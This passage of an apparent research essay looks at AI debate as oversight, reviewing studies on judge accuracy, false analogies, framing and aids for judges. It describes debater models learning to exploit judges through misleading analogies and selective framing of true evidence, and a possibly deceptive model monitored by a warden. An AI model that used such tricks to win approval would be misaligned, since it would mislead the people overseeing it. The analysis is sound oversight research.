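In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate, rewarding it for convincing a judge, which was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge again could not see the stories. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Training a single adviser to be convincing produced no such gain.

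However, in their strongest comparison, the judge saw speeches for both answers by advisers who had never seen each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's advantage in that setting may come from hearing both cases side by side rather than from rebuttals. Hearing both cases would help less against a false analogy, because someone usually needs to point out a specific difference between the things being compared.

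According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An engineer could help a layperson judge the bridge argument, but a second layperson might just add another confident opinion.

### How accuracy can rise while tricks still work

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Michael and colleagues compared judges who heard a debate with judges who heard one adviser. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the same debate in which one side argued differently. A judge can do better with a debate than with one adviser and still favour whichever side uses a certain device.

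Suppose, for illustration, that the honest side wins 65 per cent of debates when neither side uses the device, and that using it adds 9 points to a side's win rate. The honest side then wins 74 per cent of debates if only it uses the device, and 56 per cent if only the dishonest side does. The judge is right more often than not in both cases, but each debater does better by using the device, whether or not its answer is true, so training would encourage both to use it.

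The method that Arnesen and colleagues used could reward a misleading analogy if it made the judge more confident, because the method compares two speeches for the same side and favours the one expected to leave the judge more confident in that side. The judge's accuracy still rose in their experiment, so what the debaters learned was helpful on balance. But those debaters could win by finding a verified quotation that settled the question, and a judge deciding whether a bridge is relevantly like its model has no such quotation to rely on.

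If both sides learned to use the same device, such as jargon or extra length, its effects might cancel out. False analogies are less likely to cancel out, because the side with the wrong answer may have no good evidence and so more need of a bad comparison, while the honest side has to spend its time answering it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can steer a judge by how it frames truthful evidence. Alice's report on the scale model did this, although none of its measurements were false.

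In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues expect that, with current models and rules, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They add that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk on questions of value than in mathematics. Many analogies about law, policy and ethics concern questions of value.

### Tests of analogies as persuasion

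The evidence that vivid analogies persuade people is mixed. *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?*, by Barnes and Hicks, tested the household argument with surveys and experiments in the United Kingdom and found no evidence that it caused people to support cutting the deficit. People who already wanted cuts seemed to adopt the analogy to justify their view. If so, exposing its flaw might not change their minds, because their opinion never depended on it.

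Research on metaphor finds more of an effect. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* combines 91 results involving 34,783 people and finds that metaphorical messages influenced beliefs and attitudes more than literal ones. But a metaphor need not argue for anything. Calling crime a disease suggests a way of thinking about it, while an argument by analogy claims that a particular conclusion follows. *Toward a comprehensive model of analogy in persuasion*, a dissertation that tested analogies in a message about an AIDS drug's side effects, describes the evidence that analogies persuade as limited, despite their high reputation among writers on rhetoric.

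None of this shows that judges in AI debates would be safe from false analogies. People have usually heard about government debt before, and their political loyalties often shape their view of it. A judge in an AI debate may know nothing about suspension bridges and have no opinion about them, so an analogy could influence that judge more. Researchers could test this by giving judges versions of the same technical debate that contain a false analogy, the same claim stated literally, or neither. In another version, the opponent would name the relevant difference.

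### Helping the judge

Liu and colleagues suggest that before deciding, judges work through a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and each side's answers to the other. They point to similar proposals for courts but did not test a checklist. Walton's three critical questions would be an obvious starting point for a checklist on analogies.

A checklist might also make judges too suspicious. Suppose that judges reject 75 per cent of false analogies and 10 per cent of good ones, and that a checklist raises these figures to 85 and 25 per cent. If one analogy in five is false, the share of right verdicts falls from

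0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 87 per cent

to

0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 77 per cent.

The checklist would look successful in an experiment that used only false analogies. Asking judges to write down the relevant difference and why it matters might keep them from rejecting as many good analogies, since those differences are harder to find and justify.

Judges might also do better if they focused on certain kinds of evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. But physical evidence may have been more prominent in the easier stories, and nobody has shown that directing other judges towards it would make them more accurate.

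Another proposal is to add a model that advises the judge. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), such a model monitors a conversation between a person and a possibly deceptive model, and can send the person private warnings. In a debate, the warden could alert the judge to a relevant difference that the opponent had missed. But false alarms would again be a problem, and the judge would have to decide whether to trust another model. If the warden and the debaters came from the same company, they might overlook the same flaw.

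*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) changes the debaters' task by having the models work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. It reports that judges' accuracy improved by 12.9 per cent on average, and by as much as 27.5 per cent in some conditions. The approach suits analogies well, because two cooperative models could agree on the mapping and tell the judge which difference they disagree about. But a deceptive model has little incentive to help find that difference.

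A judge's confidence can help identify verdicts that need review. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, people were right 61.3 per cent of the time after a debate, but 74 per cent when they gave their confidence as at least 75 out of 100. The least certain verdicts could go to another judge. But consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, and a good false analogy might do the same, in which case the most damaging mistakes would not be reviewed.

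Several judges could vote on the answer. Carro and colleagues report that groups of people deciding by majority vote were right 43 per cent of the time before a debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the latter figure to 65.3 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individual judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time after it. Letting the groups discuss the question before deciding did not improve accuracy further. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

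Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges independently rejects a false analogy with probability q, the majority rejects it with probability

q²(3 − 2q).

This comes to about 65 per cent when q is 0.6, so the vote helps a little, but only 35 per cent when q is 0.4, because the majority outvotes the judge who saw the flaw. Adding more judges of the same kind would strengthen both effects. A panel would therefore need people who know different things, such as someone who has built a bridge.
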